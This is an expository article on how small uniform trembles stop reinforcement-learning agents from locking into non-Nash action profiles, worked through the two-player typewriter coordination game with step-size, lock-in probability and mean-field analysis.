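# How small uniform trembles keep learning agents from settling on action profiles that are not Nash equilibria

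## Games, learners and trembles: the terms needed

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies agents who play the same game many times and adjust their choices to what they experience. The agents can be people, firms or programs. Engineers use such models to run systems without a central controller. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) lists routing, network topology and resource allocation as applications. Researchers usually hope that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent would earn more by changing only its own action.

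Two agents that use simple learning rules and learn only from their own payoffs can end up repeating the same pair of actions forever, even though at least one of them would earn more by switching. This happens because each agent has received a payoff for its action so many times in a row that it has almost stopped trying others, so it never finds out whether another action would earn more. *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2015) reports that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, several reinforcement learning models end at such a profile with positive probability. A simple remedy is to let each agent occasionally pick an action at random. Stating exactly when that helps requires a few definitions and some care with the word "convergence".

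### One game, four action profiles

A finite game has a finite number of agents, each with a finite list of actions. An action profile is one action for each agent, taken together, and every profile gives each agent a number, its payoff. Two agents with two actions each make four profiles, which fit in a small table. Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer (2011), in *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games*, use this one, the typewriter game:

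| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's. A and B could be two keyboard layouts, where the agents do better if they use the same one and A is the better layout.

A best reply is an action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gets 4 from A and 2 from B, so its best reply is A. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets 2 from A and 3 from B, so its best reply is B. A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which every agent is playing a best reply to the rest. The typewriter game has two, (A, A) and (B, B). (B, B) is an equilibrium even though both agents get less there than at (A, A), because moving to (A, A) would require both to switch at once.

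The other two profiles, (A, B) and (B, A), are non-Nash profiles. At (A, B) each agent earns 2, but agent 1 would earn 3 by moving to B, and agent 2 would earn 4 by moving to A. A profile is non-Nash if even one agent could earn more by moving alone.

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every agent would lower its own payoff by deviating alone. Both pure equilibria of the typewriter game are strict. If agent 1's payoff at (A, B) were 3 instead of 2, (B, B) would still be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because agent 1 could switch to A without lowering its payoff.

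Agents can also randomise. A pure strategy puts probability one on a single action, and a mixed strategy spreads the probability over several. Payoffs then become expected payoffs. If agent 2 plays A with probability q, agent 1 expects

- 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from playing A,
- 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from playing B.

The two expected payoffs are equal when q = 1/3. So if both agents play A with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its own probabilities, and the pair of strategies is a mixed Nash equilibrium. Each agent's expected payoff is then 8/3, lower than in either pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is not strict, because each agent is indifferent between its two actions.

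### The learning rule

Each agent keeps a strategy vector x, which holds the probability with which it currently intends to choose each action. With two actions, x = (0.7, 0.3) means 70% A and 30% B. Two small numbers complete the set-up: the tremble rate λ and the step size ε. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from x with probability 1 − λ. With probability λ it trembles, meaning that it ignores x and picks uniformly at random from all its actions.
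2. It plays the action and receives a payoff u, which depends on what everyone played.
3. It changes x to x + εu(e − x), where e is the vector that puts all probability on the action it has just played.

Chasparis calls this rule perturbed learning automata. With λ = 0 it becomes the unperturbed dynamics.

As an example of one update, let x = (1/2, 1/2) and ε = 0.1, and suppose the agent plays A and receives u = 2. Then e = (1, 0), e − x = (1/2, −1/2) and εu = 0.2, so the new vector is (0.5 + 0.1, 0.5 − 0.1) = (0.6, 0.4). If the payoff were 4, the new vector would be (0.7, 0.3).

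In the typewriter game, a payoff of 2 means that the agents failed to match. If agent 1 played A and agent 2 played B, agent 1 moves to (0.6, 0.4) and agent 2 moves to (0.4, 0.6). Without trembles, the chance that they repeat this mismatch on the next step rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Even a poor payoff makes each agent more likely to repeat its action, though by less than a good payoff would, and this is how agents can start to settle on a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium.

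Another way to write the update is (1 − εu)x + εu·e, a weighted average of the old vector and the latest action. This requires εu to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every payoff in the game, which for the typewriter game means ε below 1/4. If ε is constant and εu = 0.2 at each step, an old strategy vector keeps only about 11% of its weight after ten steps. Chasparis uses a constant step size partly because agents that forget can adapt when the game changes. In the 2011 paper, ε shrinks over time, so later experiences move x less and less. Results for one version don't automatically hold for the other.

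A tremble can select the action the agent was going to play anyway, so an agent with x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.01 plays B with probability 0.005, not 0.01. More generally, with m actions the agent plays action j with probability (1 − λ)x_j + λ/m, which is always at least λ/m.

Agents also tremble independently. With two agents and λ = 0.01, at least one trembles on 1.99% of steps and both tremble on 0.01% of steps. When λ is small, an agent that trembles is nearly always the only one trembling on that step.

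Finally, the update treats intended actions and trembles the same way. An agent that starts at x = (1, 0) and never trembles will play A forever, because e − x is always zero and its vector never moves. If it trembles to B once and receives a payoff of 2, the update with ε = 0.1 moves x to (0.8, 0.2), and the agent will then sometimes choose B without trembling.

### Positive payoffs, and what an agent can see

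The analysis assumes that every payoff in the game is strictly positive, which Chasparis calls the Positive-Utility Property. When u > 0, x always moves towards the action the agent has just played, and the size of the payoff affects only how far x moves. A payoff of zero would leave x unchanged. A negative payoff would push x away from the action, possibly outside the range of valid probabilities. For example, from x = (0.1, 0.9), playing A with u = −2 and ε = 0.1 would give A a probability of −0.08.

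Chasparis and colleagues point out that a game with negative payoffs can still be analysed through an equivalent game whose payoffs are all positive. The simplest way to get one is to add the same constant to all of an agent's payoffs, which changes no best reply and therefore no Nash equilibrium, but it does change how the agent learns. Adding 10 to every payoff in the typewriter game raises the payoff for a mismatch to 12 and for the best outcome to 14, so a mismatch receives 86% as much reinforcement as the best outcome, where it used to receive half. The step size also has to come down, to below 1/14.

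Each agent sees its own action and payoff but not those of the other agents. It also does not know the payoff table, so it cannot compute a best reply. Many other models assume that agents know more. In best-reply models of network formation, for example, agents know the current network, and Chasparis notes that the Nash-Q learning algorithm implicitly requires access to the other agents' rewards.

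Agent 1 in the typewriter game observes only its own payoffs, so it cannot tell why A sometimes yields 4 and sometimes 2. The strategy vector averages over such variation, which Chasparis counts as an advantage of this family of rules when payoff measurements are noisy. The variation also makes the rule hard to analyse, because each agent's payoffs depend on other agents who are also learning.

### Three things "convergence" can mean

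Papers on these dynamics use "convergence" in at least three senses, and whether trembles exclude non-Nash profiles depends on which sense is meant.

The strongest sense of settling is lock-in, where the agents repeat one action profile forever from some step on. This can happen only without trembles. As long as λ > 0, every agent keeps playing each of its actions with probability at least λ/m, so every profile keeps recurring. Trembles therefore rule out lock-in at every profile, including Nash equilibria, so in this sense the claim that they exclude non-Nash profiles is true but not very interesting.

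A weaker notion concerns the strategy vectors instead of the actions. It requires the vectors to enter a small region around some point and stay there, though the agents may go on trembling. Using this notion, the 2011 paper gives conditions under which, for a class of games and a shrinking step size, the strategy vectors end up with probability one in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the set of Nash equilibria. They need not reach an equilibrium itself because, at an exact pure profile, an occasional tremble would still earn a payoff and pull the vector slightly inwards. The vectors therefore settle slightly off the pure profile, and the gap closes as λ goes to zero.

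With a constant step size, the agents can't even be expected to stay near a point forever. An unlikely run of trembles will eventually carry them away, and given unlimited time this will happen infinitely often. We can still ask where the agents spend most of their time in the long run. For example, two agents might alternate forever between a million steps near (A, A) and a thousand steps near (B, B). They never settle and they don't stay near either point, but they spend 99.9% of their time near (A, A).

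Chasparis proves a general result of this kind for fixed ε. In any finite game with positive payoffs, as λ goes to zero, the long-run share of time concentrates on pure strategy states, in which every agent puts probability one on the action it is playing. The profiles that keep a positive share in this limit are the stochastically stable ones. Time goes to infinity first, for a given λ, and then λ goes to zero. This order matters because setting λ to zero at the outset brings back the unperturbed dynamics, where the agents can get stuck in whichever state they happen to reach first.

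A claim about long-run time allows regular visits to a non-Nash profile, as long as they take up a small enough share of the total. A pure strategy state need not be a Nash equilibrium, so concentration on such states does not by itself rule out non-Nash profiles.

### Where the trembles come from

The word "tremble" comes from Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand". In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) wanted a stricter notion of equilibrium, because existing definitions still allowed unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. He supposed that every player might, with some tiny probability, make any possible move by mistake, and kept only the equilibria that survive as that probability goes to zero. For example, suppose two agents earn 1 each if both play A and nothing otherwise. (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium,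 since neither agent can gain by changing its action alone, but if there is any chance that the other plays A by mistake, A is the better choice, so (B, B) fails the test. Selten's mistakes are hypothetical, and his test only selects among profiles that are already equilibria. In the learning rule, agents may actually tremble at any step, and the first purpose of the trembles is to move agents away from profiles that are not equilibria. Georgios Chasparis and Jeff Shamma introduced the constant tremble into this rule. In *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement* (2008), they call it a mutation, a term from evolutionary game theory, and name it as their main change to linear reward-inaction, an older scheme from mathematical psychology. In the 2011 paper, an agent can tremble only when its strategy vector is close to pure. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning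 Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, changes how agents update x but keeps the constant uniform tremble in how they choose actions.

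## The typewriter game without trembles: how learners settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium

In the typewriter game, both agents earn 4 at (A, A), 3 at (B, B) and 2 when they fail to match. With λ = 0, learners may find one of the two equilibria, (A, A) or (B, B), but they can also repeat a mismatch forever, even though they have no conflict of interest and either agent would gain by switching alone.

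### A resting place that repels on average

Write p for the probability with which agent 1 intends to play A, and q for the same probability for agent 2. Agent 1 plays A with probability p, which raises p by ε(1 − p) times its payoff. It plays B with probability 1 − p, which lowers p by εp times its payoff. Averaging the two, and using the expected payoffs 2 + 2q from A and 3 − q from B, gives the mean-field equation for λ = 0:

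- dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)
- dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 1)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. The factor p(1 − p) is zero whenever p is 0 or 1, and likewise for q, so all four pure profiles are rest points, including the two mismatches. Chasparis and colleagues show that every pure profile is a rest point in any game. At (A, B), for example, agent 1 keeps playing A because it plays B with probability zero and so never receives the 3 that B would earn it. The only other rest point is the mixed equilibrium at p = q = 1/3.

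The mismatches are unstable rest points, though. Suppose the agents are close to (A, B), with agent 1 playing B with a small probability a and agent 2 playing A with a small probability b. In the mean-field equation, a grows at rate 1 and b at rate 2, which is what each agent would gain by switching. From this equation alone, one would conclude that the agents always leave the mismatch.

But the average is misleading here. Suppose agent 2 keeps playing B, with ε = 0.1 and a = 0.01. With probability 0.99 agent 1 plays A, earns 2, and a falls to 0.008. With probability 0.01 it plays B, earns 3, and a jumps to 0.307. On average a rises by 10%, to about 0.011, even though it falls by 20% in 99 cases out of 100. Each time agent 1 plays A, it becomes less likely to play B next time. Starting from a = 0.01, the chance that it ever plays B again while agent 2 sticks to B is just under 5%.

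### How likely lock-in is

Let y be the probability with which an agent would play anything other than its current action. Each time the profile repeats, the update multiplies y by 1 − εu. An agent that starts with y₀ therefore repeats its action at every step with probability

(1 − y₀) × (1 − (1 − εu)y₀) × (1 − (1 − εu)²y₀) × …

Whether the infinite product of the factors 1 − y is positive or zero depends on the sum of the leftover probabilities y. If no leftover exceeds 1/2, each factor is at least 4^(−y), so the product is at least 4 to the power of minus the sum, which is positive when the sum is finite. Each factor is also at most e^(−y), so the product is zero when the sum is infinite. With a fixed step size, the leftovers form a geometric series with sum y₀/(εu), which is finite for any positive payoff. The same test works for any sequence of step sizes.

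For a mismatch, starting from x = (1/2, 1/2) with ε = 0.2, the leftovers are 0.5, 0.3, 0.18, 0.108 and so on. They sum to 1.25, and the product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.82 × 0.892 × … ≈ 0.217. Both agents have to keep repeating, so the probability that they play (A, B) at the first step and at every step afterwards is 0.217², or about 4.7%. With ε = 0.1 the leftovers shrink more slowly and the probability drops to about 0.26%. The same calculation for all four profiles gives:

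| Profile repeated from the first step on | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 19.3% | 4.7% |
| (B, B) | 12.2% | 1.8% |
| (A, B) | 4.7% | 0.26% |
| (B, A) | 4.7% | 0.26% |

At ε = 0.2, the agents thus have a 9.4% chance of locking into one of the two mismatches immediately. This is only a lower bound on the chance of ending at a mismatch, because they can also switch first and lock in later. They switch at least once in about 59% of runs.

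Those runs also end in lock-in. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017) proves that in any finite game with positive payoffs, and with εu below 1, agents who never tremble eventually repeat a single profile forever with probability one. The typewriter game gives a simple illustration of why. Each agent always has an action that it plays with probability at least 1/2. With ε = 0.2, the chance that the agents play that pair of actions from now on is at least 4.7%. The worst case is a mismatched pair when both agents start from even odds. If they break the run, the same lower bound applies to the next attempt, so the chance of a hundred failures in a row is below 1%. This argument applies to equilibria and other profiles alike, except that higher payoffs lock agents in faster.

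Smaller steps do make a bad outcome less likely, because the mean-field equation leads from even odds to (A, A) and agents with a tiny ε follow it closely. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, prove a single-agent version of this, in which the agent uses the same rule to choose between two actions that pay either 1 or nothing. For every fixed step size, the agent settles on the worse action with positive probability, and this probability goes to zero as the step size does. If the better action succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 40%, and the agent starts at even odds with a step of 0.01, their upper bound on the chance of failure is about 4%. Their lower bound is around 10⁻⁷⁶, and they don't know how tight either bound is. A designer can therefore make failure rare by accepting slow learning, but can't eliminate it with a fixed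 step.

### Shrinking the steps over time

The steps can be made to shrink over time so that early luck counts for less as experience accumulates. Chasparis and colleagues use ε(k) = 1/(k^ν + 1) at step k, with ν above 1/2 and at most 1. Their Proposition 6.1 shows that if λ = 0 and every payoff in the game exceeds 1, the probability that the agents play the same profile at all future times stays above some positive number, whatever the initial strategies. The typewriter game meets the payoff condition because its lowest payoff is 2.

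One simulated run of the typewriter game at ν = 0.78 illustrates the result, with the strategy vectors converging to a non-Nash profile. The paper calls the run typical but doesn't report how often this happens. The plot covers steps 10 to 50, over which the step size ε falls from about 0.14 to 0.05. Starting the formula at k = 0, where ε is 1, would have made the demonstration too easy. A payoff of 2 would push the vector beyond the pure strategy, and the algorithm would then move it back to the nearest valid probability vector, locking it in after a single play.

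A payoff of 1 has no special meaning in a game, and the condition that payoffs exceed 1 comes from the case ν = 1. In that case, each repeat multiplies the leftover probability by 1 − u/(k + 1), so after many repeats the leftover is roughly proportional to k^(−u). Lock-in is possible only if these leftovers have a finite sum over k, which requires u > 1. The sum is finite with u = 2, where the leftover falls like 1/k², but infinite with u = 1/2, where it falls like 1/√k and the agent is certain to try something else again.

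When ν is below 1, the steps shrink more slowly and the leftover falls faster than any power of k. The sum of the leftover is then finite for every positive payoff, so lock-in is possible even when payoffs are below 1. The proposition's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary in this range. The simulation used ν = 0.78, so no rescaling of the payoffs would have removed the problem.

At ν = 1, however, the units matter a great deal:

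- With payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, the agents can lock in at all four profiles.
- Dividing every payoff by 2.5 gives 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, and now they can lock in at either equilibrium but not at a mismatch.
- Dividing by 5 gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and they can't lock in anywhere.

All three have the same best replies and equilibria. They differ for the learners because the update depends on payoffs only through the product εu, so dividing payoffs by 5 has the same effect as dividing the step size by 5. With a constant step, dividing the payoffs makes lock-in at a mismatch rarer but cannot rule it out. Chasparis noted in 2025 that even payoffs between 0 and 1 do not exclude convergence to non-Nash profiles when the step is constant.

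The single-agent results show the same threshold. Lamberton and colleagues find that an agent with steps c/(k + c) is certain to avoid the worse action exactly when c times that action's success rate is at most 1.

The condition depends on the worse action's payoff, not on the gap between the two actions' payoffs. Learners can therefore get stuck more easily on a mediocre action with a high payoff than on a terrible one.

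Even if lock-in is ruled out, the agents might keep trying other actions forever, but so rarely that their strategy vectors still settle on a mismatch. Excluding this possibility takes a separate argument, which nobody had for some time.

### Arthur's rule and the missing theorem

W. Brian Arthur's *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents* (1993) proposed a closely related rule, calibrated against data from psychological experiments on human learning. Each agent keeps a positive weight for every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each play, it adds the payoff u to the weight of the action it played, then rescales all its weights so that their total follows a fixed schedule. In the simplest version, the total at step n is gn, where g is a constant, and the step size is 1/(gn + u).

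Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm for 2x2 Games*, studied this rule with g = 1. He proved that in a two-by-two game with nondegenerate payoffs and a strict Nash equilibrium, the agents converge to some pure profile. He conjectured, but could not prove, that this profile is an equilibrium.

The conjecture is false for the typewriter game. With g = 1 and even initial weights, as the agents repeat a mismatch, each agent's probability of playing its other action is 1/2, then 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These probabilities have a finite sum, exactly 1, so lock-in has positive probability. Multiplying the probabilities of not playing the other action gives about 0.297 per agent. The agents therefore lock into (A, B) from the first step with probability 8.8%, and into one of the two mismatches with probability 17.6%.

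Posch could not apply the usual theorem here. Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that a large class of random processes has zero probability of converging to an unstable rest point. His proof requires noise near the rest point to keep pushing the process in every direction, so that it eventually moves onto a path leading away. A pure profile has no such noise, because an agent that plays A with probability one makes the same move every time and its vector does not change. Near the profile there is some noise, but it shrinks along with the probability of trying any other action. Lamberton and colleagues call a rest point like this a "noiseless trap".

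Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several earlier papers, including Arthur's, had applied Pemantle's theorem at such points anyway. They also explain why another standard theorem does not apply. It guarantees convergence to a rest point that attracts every starting point, but no pure equilibrium does so in the replicator equation, because an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

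A counterexample from Hopkins and Posch makes it unlikely that a general theorem could cover pure profiles too. In a game where one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, agents using Arthur's rule with g below 1 have a positive probability of ending up playing the worse action, even though the mean-field equation leads away from it. Whether agents can end up there therefore depends on the step sizes as well as the direction of the average motion.

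### Two step-size remedies and their price

Posch (1997), in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*, later proved convergence to the set of Nash equilibria for two-by-two games with strict equilibria. Hopkins and Posch report that the proof requires the step-size parameter g to exceed every payoff in the game. This condition matters because the leftover probability under Arthur's rule falls like n^(−u/g), so its sum is infinite whenever u is at most g.

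In the typewriter game, g = 5 would be large enough. If the agents started at even odds and repeated a mismatch 1,000 times, each would still try its other action with probability 2.8%, compared with about one in a million at g = 1. But someone has to choose g, and the agents know only the payoffs they have received so far. A designer who underestimates the largest payoff loses the guarantee, while choosing a very large g to be safe makes the agents learn very slowly.

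The second remedy avoids this choice. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's model, which economists use to describe how people play experimental games, works like Arthur's rule without the rescaling. The total weight is the initial weight plus everything the agent has earned. A higher payoff adds more weight to the chosen action but also makes the total grow faster, which shrinks later steps, and the two effects cancel. Suppose an agent starts with weight 1 on each action and keeps earning 2 from a mismatch. Its probability of playing the other action is 1/2, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. These terms are half those of the harmonic series, so their sum is infinite. With other positive payoffs the terms differ, but the sum is still infinite. Two such agents have a 0.3% chance of playing (A, B) on all of the first 100 steps, a 0.03% chance of playing it on all of the first 1,000, and zero probability of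 playing it forever.

*On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (Beggs, 2005) proves that when all players use this rule, it eliminates the strategies that repeated deletion of dominated strategies would remove. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. This result doesn't settle the typewriter game, because neither A nor B is dominated. Hopkins and Posch cover that game by showing that, in any finite game with positive payoffs, the probability of converging to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium is zero if every action starts with a positive weight.

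Their proof supplies the missing argument. An action's probability can't fall faster than roughly 1/n, so every agent plays every action infinitely often and the weight of each action grows without limit. If the strategy vectors converged to a non-Nash profile, some agent would have a better action whose probability x goes to zero, so 1/x would go to infinity. But near that profile, once the better action has enough weight, the expected next value of 1/x is at most its current value. A positive quantity with that property has a finite limit with probability one, which is a contradiction.

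They also show that in games like the typewriter game, where both agents receive the same payoff, Erev–Roth learners almost always converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, given generic payoffs. That equilibrium may still be the inferior layout (B, B) rather than (A, A).

The drawback is that such rules learn slowly. Posch notes that Arthur compared an urn rule of this kind with human behaviour and found that people exploit what they have learned much faster, at the risk of getting stuck on a poor action after a lucky start. An Erev–Roth learner also adapts more slowly as its payoffs accumulate. If it has earned 4 on each of 1,000 plays of A, the weight on A is about 4,000. If the game then changes so that B becomes the better action, the agent has to earn at least about 4,000 from B before it plays the two equally often, and usually more, because every further play of A adds to A's weight. Chasparis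 argues that these shrinking steps greatly reduce the rule's applicability, and prefers to keep the step size constant and add trembles.

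## The typewriter game with trembles: why a non-Nash profile stops being a resting place

An agent stuck at a mismatch has all but stopped playing its better action, and a constant tremble rate λ forces it to keep trying that action. Recall that with m actions it plays action s with probability

σ_s = (1 − λ)x_s + λ/m.

Trembles treat good and bad actions alike, so what happens after these forced trials depends on the payoffs.

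### The mean-field equation near a pure profile

Let U_s be the payoff an agent expects from action s, given how the others currently play. Averaging the update as in the game without trembles, but with the agent now choosing its actions according to σ instead of x, gives

dx_s/dt = U_s·σ_s − x_s(U_1σ_1 + … + U_mσ_m),

where one unit of time t stands for 1/ε steps. Now suppose the agent nearly always plays action j. The sum in brackets is then close to U_j, and σ_s is close to x_s + λ/m, so

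dx_s/dt ≈ (U_s − U_j)x_s + λU_s/m.

The first term is the replicator equation again. It makes x_s grow if s has a higher payoff than j and shrink if s has a lower one. The second term comes from the trembles and is always positive.

If s is worse than j, the two terms balance at x_s ≈ λU_s/(m(U_j − U_s)), and this is the new rest point, slightly inside the pure profile. If s is better than j, both terms are positive. There is no balance nearby, and x_s grows exponentially even from zero. In the typewriter game this gives:

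| Near the profile | Payoff now | Payoff after switching alone | Probability x_s of the unused action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A), either agent | 4 | 2 | settles at λ/2 |
| (B, B), either agent | 3 | 2 | settles at λ |
| (A, B), agent 1 | 2 | 3 | grows as 1.5λ(e^t − 1) |
| (A, B), agent 2 | 2 | 4 | grows as λ(e^(2t) − 1) |

At a mismatch, the formula for the rest point still has a solution, but it includes negative probabilities. At (A, B), it gives −1.5λ for agent 1's probability of B and −λ for agent 2's probability of A. The trembles move this rest point out of the range of valid probabilities, while they move the rest points of the two equilibria into it. In 2008, Chasparis and Shamma described a displaced rest point for every pure profile and showed that it is stable exactly when the profile is a strict equilibrium.

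### From one tremble to a lasting switch

The equation describes averages, which were misleading in the game without trembles, so we also follow a single tremble. Suppose an agent that has settled on j trembles to s once. The update raises x_s from about zero to εU_s, and each later play of j multiplies it by 1 − εU_j. The chances of choosing s intentionally on the following steps therefore add up to εU_s/(εU_j) = U_s/U_j. One trial of s thus leads on average to U_s/U_j further trials, and each of those leads on average to another U_s/U_j.

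At (A, A) the ratio is 2/4. A tremble to B leads to an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 further play of B before the agent returns to where it was. Trembles select B with probability λ/2, so the agent plays B with total probability of about λ. At (B, B) the ratio is 2/3, so each tremble to A leads on average to three plays of A, including the tremble itself, and the agent plays A with probability about 1.5λ.

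At the mismatch (A, B), the ratios are 3/2 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Both are above 1, so the trials tend to multiply. They can still die out early by chance, but another tremble will then restart them. When steps are small, the number of follow-up trials is roughly Poisson-distributed. If the other agent stays put, the standard formula for branching processes then gives a single tremble a 58% chance of starting a lasting switch when agent 1 makes it, and an 80% chance when agent 2 does.

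How long the agents stay at a mismatch depends on how λ compares with ε. If λ is much larger than ε, many trembles happen within 1/ε steps and the mean-field equation is a good approximation. Agent 2's probability of A then reaches 10% after 1.20 units of time for λ = 0.01, 2.31 for λ = 0.001 and 3.45 for λ = 0.0001. Every tenfold cut in λ adds about 1.15 units, so the escape time grows only like log(1/λ).

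If λ is much smaller than ε, the agents spend most of the time waiting for a tremble that leads to a lasting switch. The wait averages about 1.45/λ steps, or 1,450 steps for λ = 0.001. From (A, B), agent 1 makes the first lasting switch in about four cases out of ten, which moves the agents to (B, B). The mean-field equation instead always leads to (A, A), because agent 2 has more to gain and switches first. In the 2011 version of the rule, ε shrinks while λ stays fixed, so the mean-field equation eventually becomes accurate.

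### What trembling costs

Agents that have settled near an equilibrium go on trembling, and they lose some payoff each time. Near a pure equilibrium, an agent plays the worse action s with probability

σ_s ≈ (λ/m) × U_j/(U_j − U_s),

and loses U_j − U_s whenever it does so. The product is λU_j/m, from which the payoff of s has dropped out. A terrible alternative costs the agent no more in the long run than a mediocre one, because the agent plays the mediocre one more often. This breaks down only if the two payoffs are so close that the displacement is no longer small.

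An agent with m − 1 unused actions loses a share λ(m − 1)/m of its payoff to its own deviations, or λ/2 with two actions. In the typewriter game it loses the same share again to the other agent's deviations, so the agents earn about 4(1 − λ) near (A, A) and 3(1 − λ) near (B, B). For λ = 0.01, these payoffs are 3.96 and 2.97. Deliberate plays that follow a tremble cause half of the loss at (A, A) and two thirds of the loss at (B, B), and the trembles themselves cause the rest.

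Without trembles, the agents would keep the full 4 or 3 if they reached an equilibrium, but would earn 2 forever if they locked into a mismatch. Escaping a mismatch raises the payoff by at least about 1 per step, and trembling lowers it by at most 4λ per step. So trembles raise the average long-run payoff if more than roughly a fraction 4λ of runs would otherwise end in a mismatch.

The loss also depends on the size of the payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the displacement at (A, A) from λ/2 to 3λ and the loss from 4λ to 14λ. A designer who adds a constant to make all payoffs positive should keep it small.

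Lowering λ toward zero over time would also take the displacement and the payoff loss to zero, so the agents could approach an exact equilibrium instead of a nearby point. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos, 2017) shows a similar result for a different learning rule, exponential weights. Agents who see only their own payoffs reach approximate Nash equilibria if they explore at a constant rate, and converge to an exact one with probability one if the rate decreases suitably.

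Lowering λ too fast can leave the agents stuck in a mismatch. If λ = 1/k² at step k, the expected total number of trembles is finite. After step 100, the chance that either agent ever trembles again is about 2%, so two agents who have locked into a mismatch by then will almost certainly stay there. If λ = 1/k, the trembles never stop, but each agent averages only 2.3 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and another 2.3 between 10,000 and 100,000. Agents on such a schedule would also be slow to notice a change in the game.

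### Trembling only when nearly certain

Chasparis and colleagues took another route in 2011 and let the tremble rate depend on the agent's own strategy vector. They choose a threshold β slightly below 1. While an agent's largest probability is below β, the agent doesn't tremble at all. Above β, it trembles at the rate

λ × ((largest probability − β)/(1 − β))²,

which rises smoothly from zero to λ as the strategy becomes pure. The agent needs no information about the others for this, whereas in earlier work on equilibrium selection the perturbations depended on everybody's behaviour.

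With own-strategy trembles, an undecided agent does not tremble, and it has little need to, because it already tries all the actions it is undecided about. The mixed rest point of the typewriter game also stays at exactly p = q = 1/3, whereas a constant λ = 0.01 moves it to about 0.325. This makes the proofs easier, since the dynamics away from the pure profiles are the same as without trembles.

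For β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001, agents near (A, A) settle at a tremble rate of about 0.00084 instead of 0.001, which reduces their payoff loss by a modest 16%. They also leave a mismatch a little more slowly. Under the mean-field equation, the agent with more to gain takes 1.08 units of time to raise the probability of its unused action to 0.5%, compared with 0.90 under constant trembles.

Lemma 5.2 in the 2011 paper gives the precise version of the rest-point argument, for λ small enough:

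- If a pure profile is a strict Nash equilibrium, there is a rest point near it in which every action has positive probability, and this point moves continuously into the pure profile as λ goes to zero.
- If a pure profile is not a Nash equilibrium, some neighbourhood of it contains no rest point at all.

The lemma doesn't cover equilibria that are not strict, and agents can leave these just as they leave the mismatches. In the earlier variant, agent 1 earns 3 instead of 2 at (A, B), so (B, B) is no longer strict. Agent 2 sometimes trembles to A, and on those steps agent 1 does better with A. With constant trembles, agent 1 drifts towards A until agent 2 prefers A too, and both end up near (A, A). Selten's test rejects (B, B) in this game for the same reason. However, the drift is slow, taking time proportional to 1/λ rather than log(1/λ).

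### From rest points to convergence

Even without a rest point at a mismatch, the agents might cycle instead of settling. Theorem 7.1 rules this out if there is a smooth, non-negative function V of the strategy vectors that always decreases along solutions of the mean-field equation without trembles, except at rest points. Then, for β close enough to 1 and λ small enough, the strategy vectors converge with probability one to a set inside a small neighbourhood of the rest points. These rest points are the interior ones, which are all mixed Nash equilibria, and the slightly displaced pure equilibria.

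The proof shows that the agents can't stay outside the neighbourhood forever. While they are outside, each step lowers V on average by at least a constant times the step size ε(k) = 1/(k^ν + 1), up to an error of order ε(k)². The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum, so the errors can't cancel the decreases. If the agents never entered the neighbourhood, V would fall without limit, which is impossible because V is non-negative.

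For the typewriter game, V can be 4 minus the expected payoff f that both agents share. Without trembles,

df/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)² + q(1 − q)(3p − 1)²,

which is never negative but is zero at all four pure profiles, including the mismatches. With trembles, f rises at a rate of 5.5λ at a mismatch, so the agents can't stall there. Chasparis and colleagues show that the same construction works whenever a single function has each agent's expected payoffs as its slopes. Games with this property are a class of potential games, and they include every game in which all agents receive the same payoff and congestion games with linear costs.

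The paper also assumes that every rest point without trembles is either pure or in the interior, where each agent uses all of its actions. This is more restrictive than it looks, although the paper describes it as true of all but trivial cases. Suppose the typewriter game had a third layout, C, which pays 5 if both agents use it and 2 in a mismatch. If both agents play A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 and never C, they earn 8/3 from each action they use. This is a rest point that is neither pure nor interior, so the theorem covers the game with two layouts but not this version with three. Chasparis's later analysis for a fixed step size doesn't need the assumption.

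### Starting from (B, A)

Chasparis and colleagues illustrate the theorem by solving the mean-field equation for β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001, starting exactly at the mismatch (B, A). The solution moves away, and they write that it converges to (B, B).

Their equations lead to (A, A) instead. At (B, A), agent 1 gains 2 by switching to A, and agent 2 gains only 1 by switching to B. Agent 1's probability of A passes 0.5% at t ≈ 1.08, and its trembles switch off there. Agent 2's probability of B doesn't reach 0.5% until t ≈ 1.88, when agent 1's probability of A is already about 2.5%.

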